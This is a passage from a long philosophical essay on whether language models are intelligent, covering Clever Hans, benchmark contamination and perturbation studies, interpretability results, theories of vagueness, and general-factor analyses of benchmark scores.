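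This seems right, and it doesn't require a prejudice against machines. A language model might sound thoughtful simply because the people who wrote its training text were thoughtful. That is hardly a concern with a child, who has read much less. When appearance stops being good evidence, other evidence can take its place. The suspicious shopper can cut the apple open, taste it or plant the pips. But Maudlin told another commenter that no performance, however good, would persuade him by itself. The fruit example doesn't support so strong a claim, because a well-painted wax apple looks real but will not grow into a tree.

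### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

The best-known case of seemingly intelligent behaviour with a simpler cause is that of a horse called Hans. In the early 1900s, his owner, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him answering questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to add fractions, tell the time and read. In September 1904, a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no sign of trickery. Hans could even answer strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a secret code between horse and owner.

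Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse more carefully, and described the results in *Clever Hans* (1907). He varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap out a number printed on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card, and 8% of the time if not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of these 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when a questioner knew the total.

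Hans was evidently getting the answers from the people around him, and Pfungst used blinkers to find out how. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads moved up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose, without asking anything. Later he played the horse in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while visitors concentrated on a number. All but two of the 25 visitors gave him the same signal without knowing it.

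The commission looked for fraud and found none, because von Osten was as deceived as everyone else. Watching more performances of the same kind wouldn't have helped either. Pfungst found the answer by thinking of a specific alternative, that the horse was watching people, and arranging conditions in which only a horse that could count would succeed.

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already stated a rule for such cases in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). The rule, now known as Morgan's canon, is that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could let himself out of the garden by lifting the latch of the gate with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to push his head through the railings at various places until he happened to lift the latch, and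 he found the right place faster as the weeks went by. A visitor who had not seen him learn might have supposed that Tony understood latches, so here too, knowing how an ability arose changed what it was reasonable to infer from it.

Morgan later added that his canon allows a higher explanation when we have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty, so it isn't a presumption that the lower explanation is true, as people sometimes read it. The lower explanation also has to fit what happens. Pfungst's correctly predicted that the horse would fail at arithmetic when it wore blinkers. Someone who calls a language model "just autocomplete" should likewise be able to name a task at which it will fail for that reason. If the model succeeds, we have learned nothing from the description about what it can do.

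Like Clever Hans, a program can give correct answers by relying on an unintended cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen, Binder and colleagues examined a program that recognised pictures of horses very well. Many of the horse pictures in its training data came from one photographer and had a copyright notice in the corner, and the program was relying on that notice. When the researchers pasted the same notice onto a picture of a sports car, the program classified the car as a horse.

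### Separating ability from memory

A language model may have seen the test questions during training. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are on the public web, where developers also collect training text. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, like a very small part of Block's table.

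No list of questions can completely rule out an unintelligent process. Maguire, Moser and Maguire give a short proof in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*. Suppose an examiner asks a hidden program finitely many questions and concludes from the answers that it computes a certain function. Another program gives the same answers to all those questions but a wrong answer to one the examiner never asked, so the examiner would wrongly draw the same conclusion about it. We accept the same risk with students, any of whom might happen to have memorised exactly the right answers. Maguire and colleagues conclude that a good exam can't give certainty but can give great confidence if students can't predict the questions, the questions come from many parts of the subject, and no single technique answers them all.

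Developers can search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders usually can't, because few companies publish their data. Outsiders can instead write a new test of the same difficulty and compare scores. Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), with about a thousand new problems modelled on a popular benchmark. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

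Another method is to alter problems that a model may have seen. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, which shouldn't matter to someone who understands them, and found that models' scores varied between versions. They also added irrelevant remarks. In a problem about how many kiwis somebody picked over three days, they added that five were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to about 65%. The models were from 2024, so the result is better evidence that the method can find a weakness than evidence that the latest models have it.

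The reverse test keeps the wording nearly the same but changes what the problem requires. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to 279 hard competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points, and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about 13. Some of the loss is probably due to the new problems being harder, as it would be for people. But the paper also found models applying the original method where it no longer worked. A student who has memorised a method without understanding why it works makes the same mistake, which is a failure of understanding, though a much less complete one than copying an answer.

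A third approach is to remove something that the answer should depend on, whereas Pfungst showed that Hans depended on a cue he should not have needed. Gu, Fu, Liu and colleagues tried this with leading models on medical benchmarks in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025). The models often remained accurate when key inputs were missing, such as the image that a question was about, yet small changes elsewhere could change their answers. A model that answers correctly without the image must be using something else, which may be the wording of the question or the list of possible answers.

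Unpublished problems are the cleanest test. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck, Baltadzhiev and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and experts marked the full proofs. Nearly all the models scored below 5%, although several had done well in competitions that asked only for a final number. The result was correct about the models tested, and it looked like strong evidence that their earlier scores did not reflect real mathematical ability, but it did not show what language models in general could do. Four months later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the competition's own markers gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

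New olympiad problems still resemble old ones, and contestants train on old ones too. Open research problems are a stronger test because no one has an answer to leak, but it can be hard to tell which problems are open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, pointed out that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found solutions in published papers, which was useful but different from solving the problems itself. By early 2026, models had also produced correct new proofs for a few Erdős problems. Sceptics couldn't explain those proofs as recalled answers and had to find another explanation.

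### The "statistical approximation" objection

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply to Chen's group, the sceptics Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accept that AI proofs of open mathematical problems are correct. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they say that the results mainly reflect an ability to search quickly through existing techniques and recombine them, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. More generally, they accuse those who announce AGI of mistaking "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" for intelligence, and of weakening its definition.

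The three critics mainly argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from photographs that did not. The pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen. The critics say that this doesn't imply abstraction, or any flexible reasoning outside the trained task. The example shows that success on new questions isn't conclusive evidence of intelligence. The pigeons couldn't have memorised the new photographs, so they had learnt something general, but it may have been only which combinations of shape and colour usually lead to food.

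Their evidence about language models comes from *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo, Di Marco and colleagues, 2025), which compared six language models' verdicts on the reliability of news websites with ratings by two professional organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. In another experiment, models and non-expert people followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content from the site, giving a verdict and justifying it.

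The models' verdicts often agreed with the human ones, but the criteria differed systematically. Loru and colleagues think that the models relied partly on associations between words and sometimes judged a text's reliability by its form. The models' ratings also showed political asymmetries. According to Marcus and his co-authors' summary of the findings, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence about a controversial site was mixed, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking.

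The difference in confidence is the most troubling of these findings because it will eventually lead to different behaviour. Someone who can't tell a well-supported verdict from a guess will do badly when the evidence is thin. The difference in criteria is harder to interpret because both people and models reported their own criteria, and such reports don't reliably identify what influenced a verdict. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position.

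A different process also isn't necessarily worse. One person might multiply 25 by 16 in columns, while another takes a quarter of 1,600. Both get 400, and both can multiply. We would doubt that one of them could multiply only if we found that their method failed on other numbers or that they had memorised this answer. The three critics need to show that the models' methods fail in this way, not just that they differ from ours. Their examples of overconfidence and unstable medical answers begin to show this for the models that the researchers tested.

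In another letter in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen's group treats people and language models as two black boxes and judges both by their outputs. He argues that the cases differ because we got the concept of intelligence from people and have no rival explanation of their behaviour. Engineers designed language models, however, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He holds that this mechanism is sufficient to explain what the models do, so we need not add intelligence to the explanation. On his view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

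There is a real asymmetry here, much like the one Maudlin describes. But no machine could meet Vannacci's standard, since the mechanism of any working machine fully accounts for its behaviour. Very probably no human being could meet it either, once neuroscience was complete. "It predicts the next word" also describes only the task that engineers set the model during training, not how the model performs it. One could predict the last word of a detective story by guessing a common surname or by working out who did it. Both methods are next-word prediction, but only the first is unintelligent. To tell them apart, we would have to examine the steps behind an output, which Vannacci accepts are difficult to retrace because of the model's internal complexity.

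### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to infer what a creature knows from what it does, and they distinguish competence, its underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses the thread of a long sentence still knows the grammar of English. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should make the same distinction for machines. A machine may fail where a person succeeds either because it lacks the ability or because the test put it under a constraint that the person didn't face.

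Some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision has come from asking people and programs different questions. Engineers can make images that look like meaningless patterns to us but that a vision program confidently labels as, say, a robin or a chainsaw. People took this to show that such programs see nothing the way we do. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone pointed out that the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while human viewers were free to say "that's just static". In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), they gave people the same kind of restricted choice and asked them to guess the machine's label. People chose it far more often than chance.

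The distinction between competence and performance helps to answer the statistical approximation objection, though it doesn't favour either side. Hans performed well without competence in arithmetic. The models that subtracted the small kiwis might lack competence, or they might have it but be misled by a habit, learned from school problems, of using every number they are given. One could test this by telling the models that some details may be irrelevant. If the errors disappear, the models had the ability, but if the errors persist with every kind of instruction, it becomes much more plausible that they never had it.

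Loru and colleagues had already done part of what Firestone recommends by giving people and models the same procedure. The overconfidence they found could still reflect performance rather than competence. Companies train chatbots to give helpful answers, and a chatbot may state a verdict firmly even if it would give that verdict only a 60% chance when asked for a number. That would be a serious fault in an adviser, but it differs from having no idea how strong the evidence is, and the experiment as described doesn't separate the two.

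### Evidence from inside the models

Looking at the mechanism is the most direct way to find out whether an answer comes from memory or from working something out. Block thought that knowing how his machine worked inside would settle the matter, and he was surely right about that machine. Real neural networks are harder to understand, since they can contain billions or trillions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers have had the most success with small ones.

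In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 112 plus 3 is 2. They showed it only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right and nearly all of the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it suddenly began to get the others right too. The researchers found that it had learnt to represent each number as a rotation around a circle and to add numbers by combining the rotations. To check this, they removed the parts of the network that did the calculation, which ruined its answers. Removing the rest did not.

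The network answered the sums it had seen in training equally well before and after this change from recalling answers to working them out. No test made up of those sums could have distinguished the two processes, but an unseen sum or an examination of the network's internals could. The change also shows that training a network to predict answers doesn't determine which kind of process it will end up with, since the same network, with the same task and data, first had one and then the other.

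Large language models contain a mixture of such processes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity that represented Texas, which then led to "Austin". Replacing this activity with the pattern for California made the model answer "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore contributed to the answer, and the model was not relying only on a memorised association of "Dallas", "state" and "capital" with "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

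When the same model added 36 and 59, one pathway roughly estimated the total while another found its last digit. The second pathway used something quite like a small lookup table, which stored the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. People who learnt addition tables at school have memorised the same fact. Storing a hundred such facts and combining them to add unfamiliar numbers is very different from storing every sum, and Block's argument gives no reason to call it unintelligent. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence about the process, as the shoppers' accounts were.

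Lindsey and colleagues work with a simplified copy of the model, which may not always behave as the original does, and they report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Finding a representation of Texas doesn't show how much of the model's other behaviour works the same way. It is evidence against the claim that the answer about Dallas was a stored reply, and researchers can test other answers this way, one at a time.

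## Intelligence as a concept without a sharp boundary

"Intelligent" seems to be a vague concept, like "tall", with clear cases on both sides and borderline cases between them. Two people who know that a man is 180 centimetres tall may still disagree about whether he is tall, and measuring him again won't help, because they disagree about what counts as tall. Similarly, researchers who knew exactly which of a machine's abilities were real and which came from memorised replies might still disagree about whether the machine was intelligent.

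We can settle some borderline cases by finding out more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, but can calculate his body mass index. Other cases stay borderline whatever we find out. For example, no research will reveal the smallest number of grains that make a heap. Machines present both kinds of case. Better tests can show whether a model had memorised an olympiad problem, but perhaps nothing could show whether a machine that reasons well and plans badly is intelligent.

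### The sorites argument

Philosophers usually credit the puzzle of the heap to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. They call it the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make a heap out of something that wasn't one. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap. The same argument works for intelligence:

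1. A machine with no cognitive abilities is not intelligent.
2. If a machine is not intelligent, giving it one more ability does not make it intelligent.
3. So a machine with one ability is not intelligent, nor is a machine with two, nor a machine with three, and so on.
4. Therefore a machine with every ability that people have is not intelligent.

The argument doesn't depend on anything about machines, though its conclusion may sound right to someone who doubts that they can be intelligent. Learning one more word doesn't make a baby intelligent, so the same reasoning would show that no child ever becomes intelligent. It also works in reverse. An adult who forgets how to do long division is still intelligent, and forgetting one more thing doesn't change that, so by repeating this step we could prove that a stone is intelligent.

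The argument is tempting only if the steps are small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that neighbouring cases in such a series must differ only slightly. Learning to multiply two-digit numbers is a small enough step, but few people would be sure that acquiring all of language makes no difference to whether something is intelligent.

The logician George Boolos observed that we can see such a premise is false without going through the whole chain. If one more day never turned a child into a non-child, anyone who was a child at one day old would still be a child at a hundred years. The second premise about intelligence must be false too, even if we can't say at which ability it fails. So a critic may be right that chess, translation and theorem proving are each not enough to make a machine intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a machine with all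 of these abilities, and thousands more, isn't intelligent.

### Games, life and intelligence

If "intelligent" is a cluster concept, many features count towards being intelligent but none is required, so no single ability marks the boundary. The best-known example of a cluster concept is "game", from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what all games have in common. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Family Resemblance* (2020) reprints, he warns against assuming that there must be something, and tells the reader "don't think, but look!" Chess has winners and losers, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall and catching it does not. Patience has no opponent, and ring-a-ring o' roses takes almost no skill. Wittgenstein compared the likenesses between games to those in a family, where some members share a build and others a way of walking.

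The concept of life also seems to lack a sharp boundary. Living things typically grow, take in energy, repair themselves, respond to their surroundings, reproduce and evolve. A mule is alive although it can't reproduce. A fire grows, consumes fuel and spreads, but it isn't alive. Viruses have genes and evolve, but they can't reproduce without a host cell, and biologists still disagree about whether they are alive. Biologists study viruses without having settled the question, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle it.

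Likeness alone can't define a cluster concept, because everything is like everything else in some respect. Like a game, a war has sides, tactics and winners, but it isn't a game. We also need some idea of which features count, how much each one counts and how much is enough. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives "intelligent" as an example of a word that leaves open which qualities of behaviour matter and how to combine them. Once we have chosen a comparison group, "tall" leaves open only the height at which it begins to apply, so there are more ways to disagree about who is intelligent than about who is tall. Chen and his colleagues hold that there is no bright line, and they rely on clear cases to show how much breadth and depth is enough.

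### Whether there was a first moment

Three theories of vagueness give different answers to whether a machine that becomes intelligent gradually has a first moment at which it is intelligent: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists all three among the most popular theories of vagueness.

According to the epistemic theory, vague words such as "intelligent" have sharp boundaries, and vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. If a machine gained abilities one at a time, one particular ability, perhaps the 4,017th, would make it intelligent, and nobody would ever know which. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the theory, holds that a word's boundary depends on how a whole community uses it, in a way that is very hard to work out. He argues that we can't find the boundary because someone who called the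 machine intelligent just after it crossed the line would probably have said the same just before, when it was false. She would therefore be right only by luck, and wouldn't know that the machine was intelligent.

This theory preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false, but even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe. We seem to use "intelligent" too loosely for the word to have an exact cutoff, just as it seems implausible that a person could become old within a single minute.

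Supervaluationism counts a statement containing a vague word as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose a machine gains abilities one at a time until it is clearly intelligent. On every acceptable way of drawing the line, some ability is the first to make the machine intelligent, so it is true that there was a first moment at which it was intelligent. But the ability differs depending on where the line is drawn, so it is not true of any particular moment that it was the first. This seems odd because we normally expect a claim that something exists to be true only if some particular thing makes it true. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, accepts the oddity because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

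Degree theories hold that a statement can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. "The machine is intelligent" gradually becomes truer, with no single moment at which it switches from false to true. The sorites fails because its second premise is slightly less than true at many of the steps. If a new ability lowers the truth of "the machine is not intelligent" from 0.60 to 0.59, then on a standard rule the claim "if it wasn't intelligent before, it isn't now" has a truth of 0.99. A hundred shortfalls this small can lead from a truth to a falsehood.

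It is hard to say what makes a sentence 0.59 true and not 0.60. Degrees of truth also put all cases in a single order, which doesn't suit concepts with several dimensions. Two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness without either being redder. Similarly, one machine may be better at mathematics and another at understanding people, and neither has to be more intelligent.

All of these theories accept that some cases are clear, but none offers a way to find the first moment at which the concept applies. A company can write an exact definition of AGI into a contract, just as a law can set the end of childhood at eighteen. Such a definition fixes the word's meaning for a particular purpose, but it doesn't show where the ordinary concept begins to apply.

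### An illustration with ten abilities

The following example uses invented numbers and is not a proposed test. A machine acquires ten abilities one at a time, beginning with conversation and ending with the ability to learn new skills from a few examples. Each ability counts equally. Reasonable people disagree about how many abilities are enough for intelligence, and the six acceptable thresholds run from four to nine.

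The machine meets none of the six thresholds with three abilities, one with four, and one more with each further ability until it meets all six with nine. A supervaluationist would say that "the machine is intelligent" is false up to three abilities, neither true nor false from four to eight, and true from nine. A degree theorist might call the statement half true when the machine has six abilities, because it meets three of the six thresholds. An epistemicist who thought each threshold equally likely to be the real boundary would give a machine with six abilities a 50% chance of being intelligent.

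Each ability from the fourth to the ninth makes the verdict more secure by the same amount. The ninth satisfies the strictest judge only because eight came before it, and any of the others would have done the same in its place. The limits of four and nine aren't exact either. Someone might think three abilities enough, or insist on all ten, and there is no sharp point at which such opinions stop being reasonable. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, which means that it can be unclear whether something is a borderline case.

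Moderate thresholds are probably also more common than extreme ones. In 1907, the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed representing vague words by probabilities that change smoothly instead of jumping at a single point. Égré illustrates this with thresholds for "tall" that form a bell curve around 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 180 centimetres is tall by half of the thresholds, a man of 185 by about 84% of them, and a man of 190 by about 98%. The second five centimetres add less than the first because fewer thresholds lie that far above the average.

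People may also weight the abilities differently. Someone who shares Turing's interest in conversation gives it 4 points out of 10 and divides the other 6 equally among the remaining nine abilities. Someone who agrees with Chollet about the importance of acquiring new skills gives 4 points to learning and divides the rest in the same way. A third person still gives each ability one point. The thresholds again run from four to nine, now in points, so the three weightings give eighteen possible standards. The table shows how many the machine meets.

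| Abilities so far | Equal weights (of 6) | Conversation counts most (of 6) | Learning counts most (of 6) | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

With equal weights, people disagreed only while the machine had between four and eight abilities. When they weight the abilities differently, they disagree from the first ability to the ninth. A machine with nine abilities meets every threshold on two of the weightings, but the person who cares most about learning gives it only 6 points, which meets three of her six thresholds. Another excellent conversation won't change her mind, and she isn't making a mistake about the machine. Everyone agrees once it has the tenth ability,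 even though their weights still differ, because a machine with all the abilities scores 10 on any weighting.

### Whether understanding differs in kind

The illustration assumes that each ability takes a machine some way towards intelligence. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) denies this in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He compares the definition that Chen's group uses with defining gold as a yellow metal, which would not help a miner tell gold from pyrite. He says that being good at mathematics, language and science follows from being intelligent, much as being clear and liquid follows from the chemical composition of water. In his view, intelligence itself consists of connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

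Feser argues that computers lack these capacities because they respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings. Better programs give a more convincing simulation, just as the stage magicians Penn and Teller might invent better tricks without getting any closer to real magic. He thinks we already know this from the methods computers use, rather than inferring it as the best explanation of the evidence. He therefore holds that the second premise of the sorites is true of computers, since no number of imitations adds up to the real thing. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas disagrees, and his essay for the Long Now Foundation describes other critics who hold that a model can only be a simulacrum of intelligence, whatever it does.

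Feser is right that a difference in kind can lie behind a gradual change in the evidence. Gold and pyrite differ in kind, even if an assayer needs several tests to be sure which is which. But if his argument about symbols applied to brains, it would also rule out understanding in people. A nerve cell responds to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, yet people understand what they read. Feser can reply, as he argues elsewhere, that human thought is not wholly physical, but his objection then depends on a view that many people who doubt that machines are intelligent would reject. The comparison with magic doesn't remove this difficulty, because we know that sleight of hand can't produce real magic, whereas it is still disputed whether a physical process can produce understanding.

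The capacities that Feser lists also seem to come in degrees. Many young children can recite the numbers up to ten before they understand them. For months, a child may correctly hand over one or two toys when asked but grab a random handful when asked for five. She doesn't seem to acquire the concept of number on any particular day. Feser mentions that immaturity can keep intelligence from showing, so he could say that she was intelligent all along. In that case, he would be attributing intelligence to her because she is human and not because of what she can do.

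One commenter on Feser's post asked him for an example of something computers will never do because it requires intelligence. Feser gives none in the post. He says that programs sometimes get shades of meaning wrong, but allows that more data might correct this. If nothing a machine did could count against Feser's view, a machine's failures can't support it either.

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell makes the more modest and defensible claim that language models may appear to understand language without understanding it as humans do. This leaves open that they understand some of it, or understand it differently, as one would expect of a borderline case.

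### Proposed necessary conditions

Intelligence may come in degrees and still require certain capacities. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes twenty-three requirements derived from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. He argues that none of the requirements reduces to another, so progress on one doesn't bring progress on the rest, and a high score on a single benchmark can't show that a system meets them all.

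In the ten-ability illustration, an ability is necessary if it has more than 6 of the 10 points, because a machine without it can't reach even the lowest threshold. Such a requirement delays the point at which a machine counts as intelligent, but it need not create a sharp boundary, because the machine may acquire the ability gradually. A program that has only read about apples has a weak connection to them, if it has any. One that has seen a million photographs of apples has a stronger connection, and a robot that picks them has a stronger one still. If symbol grounding is necessary for intelligence, we still have to ask how much of it is enough, and some cases will be borderline.

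It is also hard to find a demanding requirement that every intelligent person meets. In 1953, a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could not form lasting memories of new facts or events, but two years later he scored above average on an intelligence test. His case casts doubt on the view, held by some people, that a machine can't be intelligent if it stops learning after training. Similarly, some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess. These cases show that someone can remain intelligent after losing an ability that seemed essential. They don't show that a mind could develop without that ability, because these people had normal memory or language earlier in life.

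Bakshi acknowledges that human beings are the only example of general intelligence we can study. To avoid mistaking human peculiarities for requirements, he keeps a property only if a system without it would fall short in some substantial class of tasks. Sight would pass that test, since a blind person can't judge the colours of a painting, but blind people are plainly intelligent. Bakshi also applies other tests, such as requiring support from at least two independent traditions of research, and he describes his list as a map of candidates. His evidence better supports treating these properties as counting towards general intelligence than as necessary for having any.

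The most restrictive proposal is that intelligence requires a biological basis. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* describes language models as tools and quotes the philosopher Alva Noë's claim that any intelligence near pencils or calculators is "the intelligence of their users and inventors". The proposal could mean that machines will always fail at some tasks, in which case we can look for those tasks. It could also mean that nothing a machine did would count as intelligent, but then its defenders have to explain why being alive matters more to intelligence than being able to reason.

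### Whether to drop the word

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since its inventors used it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. She thinks using one name for all of them creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn to do anything. In her view, defining the term by comparison with human intelligence doesn't help, because that concept is itself ill-defined and comes from race science and the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities.

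Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim to have built AGI is undefined, rather than false, until it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Even then, a tiny change in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose a machine must pass 90% of its tasks and passes exactly 90%. If tasks it always fails replace a random 1% of the mix, its score falls to 89.1% and it no longer qualifies.

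A machine that passed 99% of the tasks would still qualify easily after the same change. Majumdar gives good reasons to state the tasks and the threshold, but someone who has stated them can also check whether the verdict depends on them. In the ten-ability illustration, the choice of weights and threshold heavily affected the verdict on a machine with six abilities but had no effect on the verdict for a machine with all ten.

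Bender's history is a good reason to distrust any single score for intelligence, but a cluster concept doesn't need one. We can also ask whether a particular chatbot is intelligent without assuming it has anything in common with a face-matching program. "Healthy" is a useful word even though people disagree about what it takes to be healthy. Égré explains how a vague word can be informative. If you hear that Safia is tall, you can't rule out any particular height, but you should think greater heights more probable than before. Likewise, if you hear that an unfamiliar machine is intelligent, you should be more confident that it will cope with tasks nobody has mentioned.

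That confidence is justified only if the abilities tend to come together, as they largely do in people. If a machine can prove theorems but can't keep track of a simple errand, calling it intelligent does little to help you predict what else it can do. It is then better to follow Bender and discuss what specific systems do.

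## What uneven abilities show about general intelligence

Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on other kinds too, which is why one test can reveal a lot about a person. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when one score doesn't help predict another and 1 when it predicts it perfectly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that the higher scorer of two people on one test has a two-in-three chance of scoring higher on the other.

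Spearman's general factor is a single number for each person, calculated to account for as much as possible of the differences in scores across all the tests. It accounts for 40 to 50% of them, and the rest come from more specific abilities and from accidents such as a bad night's sleep. The choice of tests matters little as long as they are varied. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

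Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed a "mental energy" that every task uses. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small processes and any two tests happened to share some of them. On a more recent theory, improving one ability helps improve others, as when a child who reads well picks up words that later help her with history. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity produces it. The pattern is enough to infer from someone's vocabulary that she can probably follow an argument. But psychologists found the pattern in people, who have similar brains and childhoods, and it may not hold for machines.

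### Common factors in AI benchmark scores

Researchers look for the same pattern in machines by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates, they had 591 language models and twelve tests of arithmetic, common sense, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73 and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, both higher than the human figures.

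Later studies found even stronger common factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The figure in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) is 79.4%. Krakauer reports 90%, but he had complete scores for only 19 models on five benchmarks.

A single score doesn't capture all the differences in models' abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found several distinct but related abilities, including comprehension and reasoning, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability score, which predicts its benchmark results well. But it also cites an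 analysis that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to be good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

The common factor is so strong partly for ordinary reasons. Ilić and Gignac note that many of their tests contain hundreds of questions and that models don't get tired, so luck affects the scores less. Their tests were also fairly alike, and none involved spatial ability. Krakauer adds that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. This makes their abilities correlate, much as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages. When he subtracted the improvement over time, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large.

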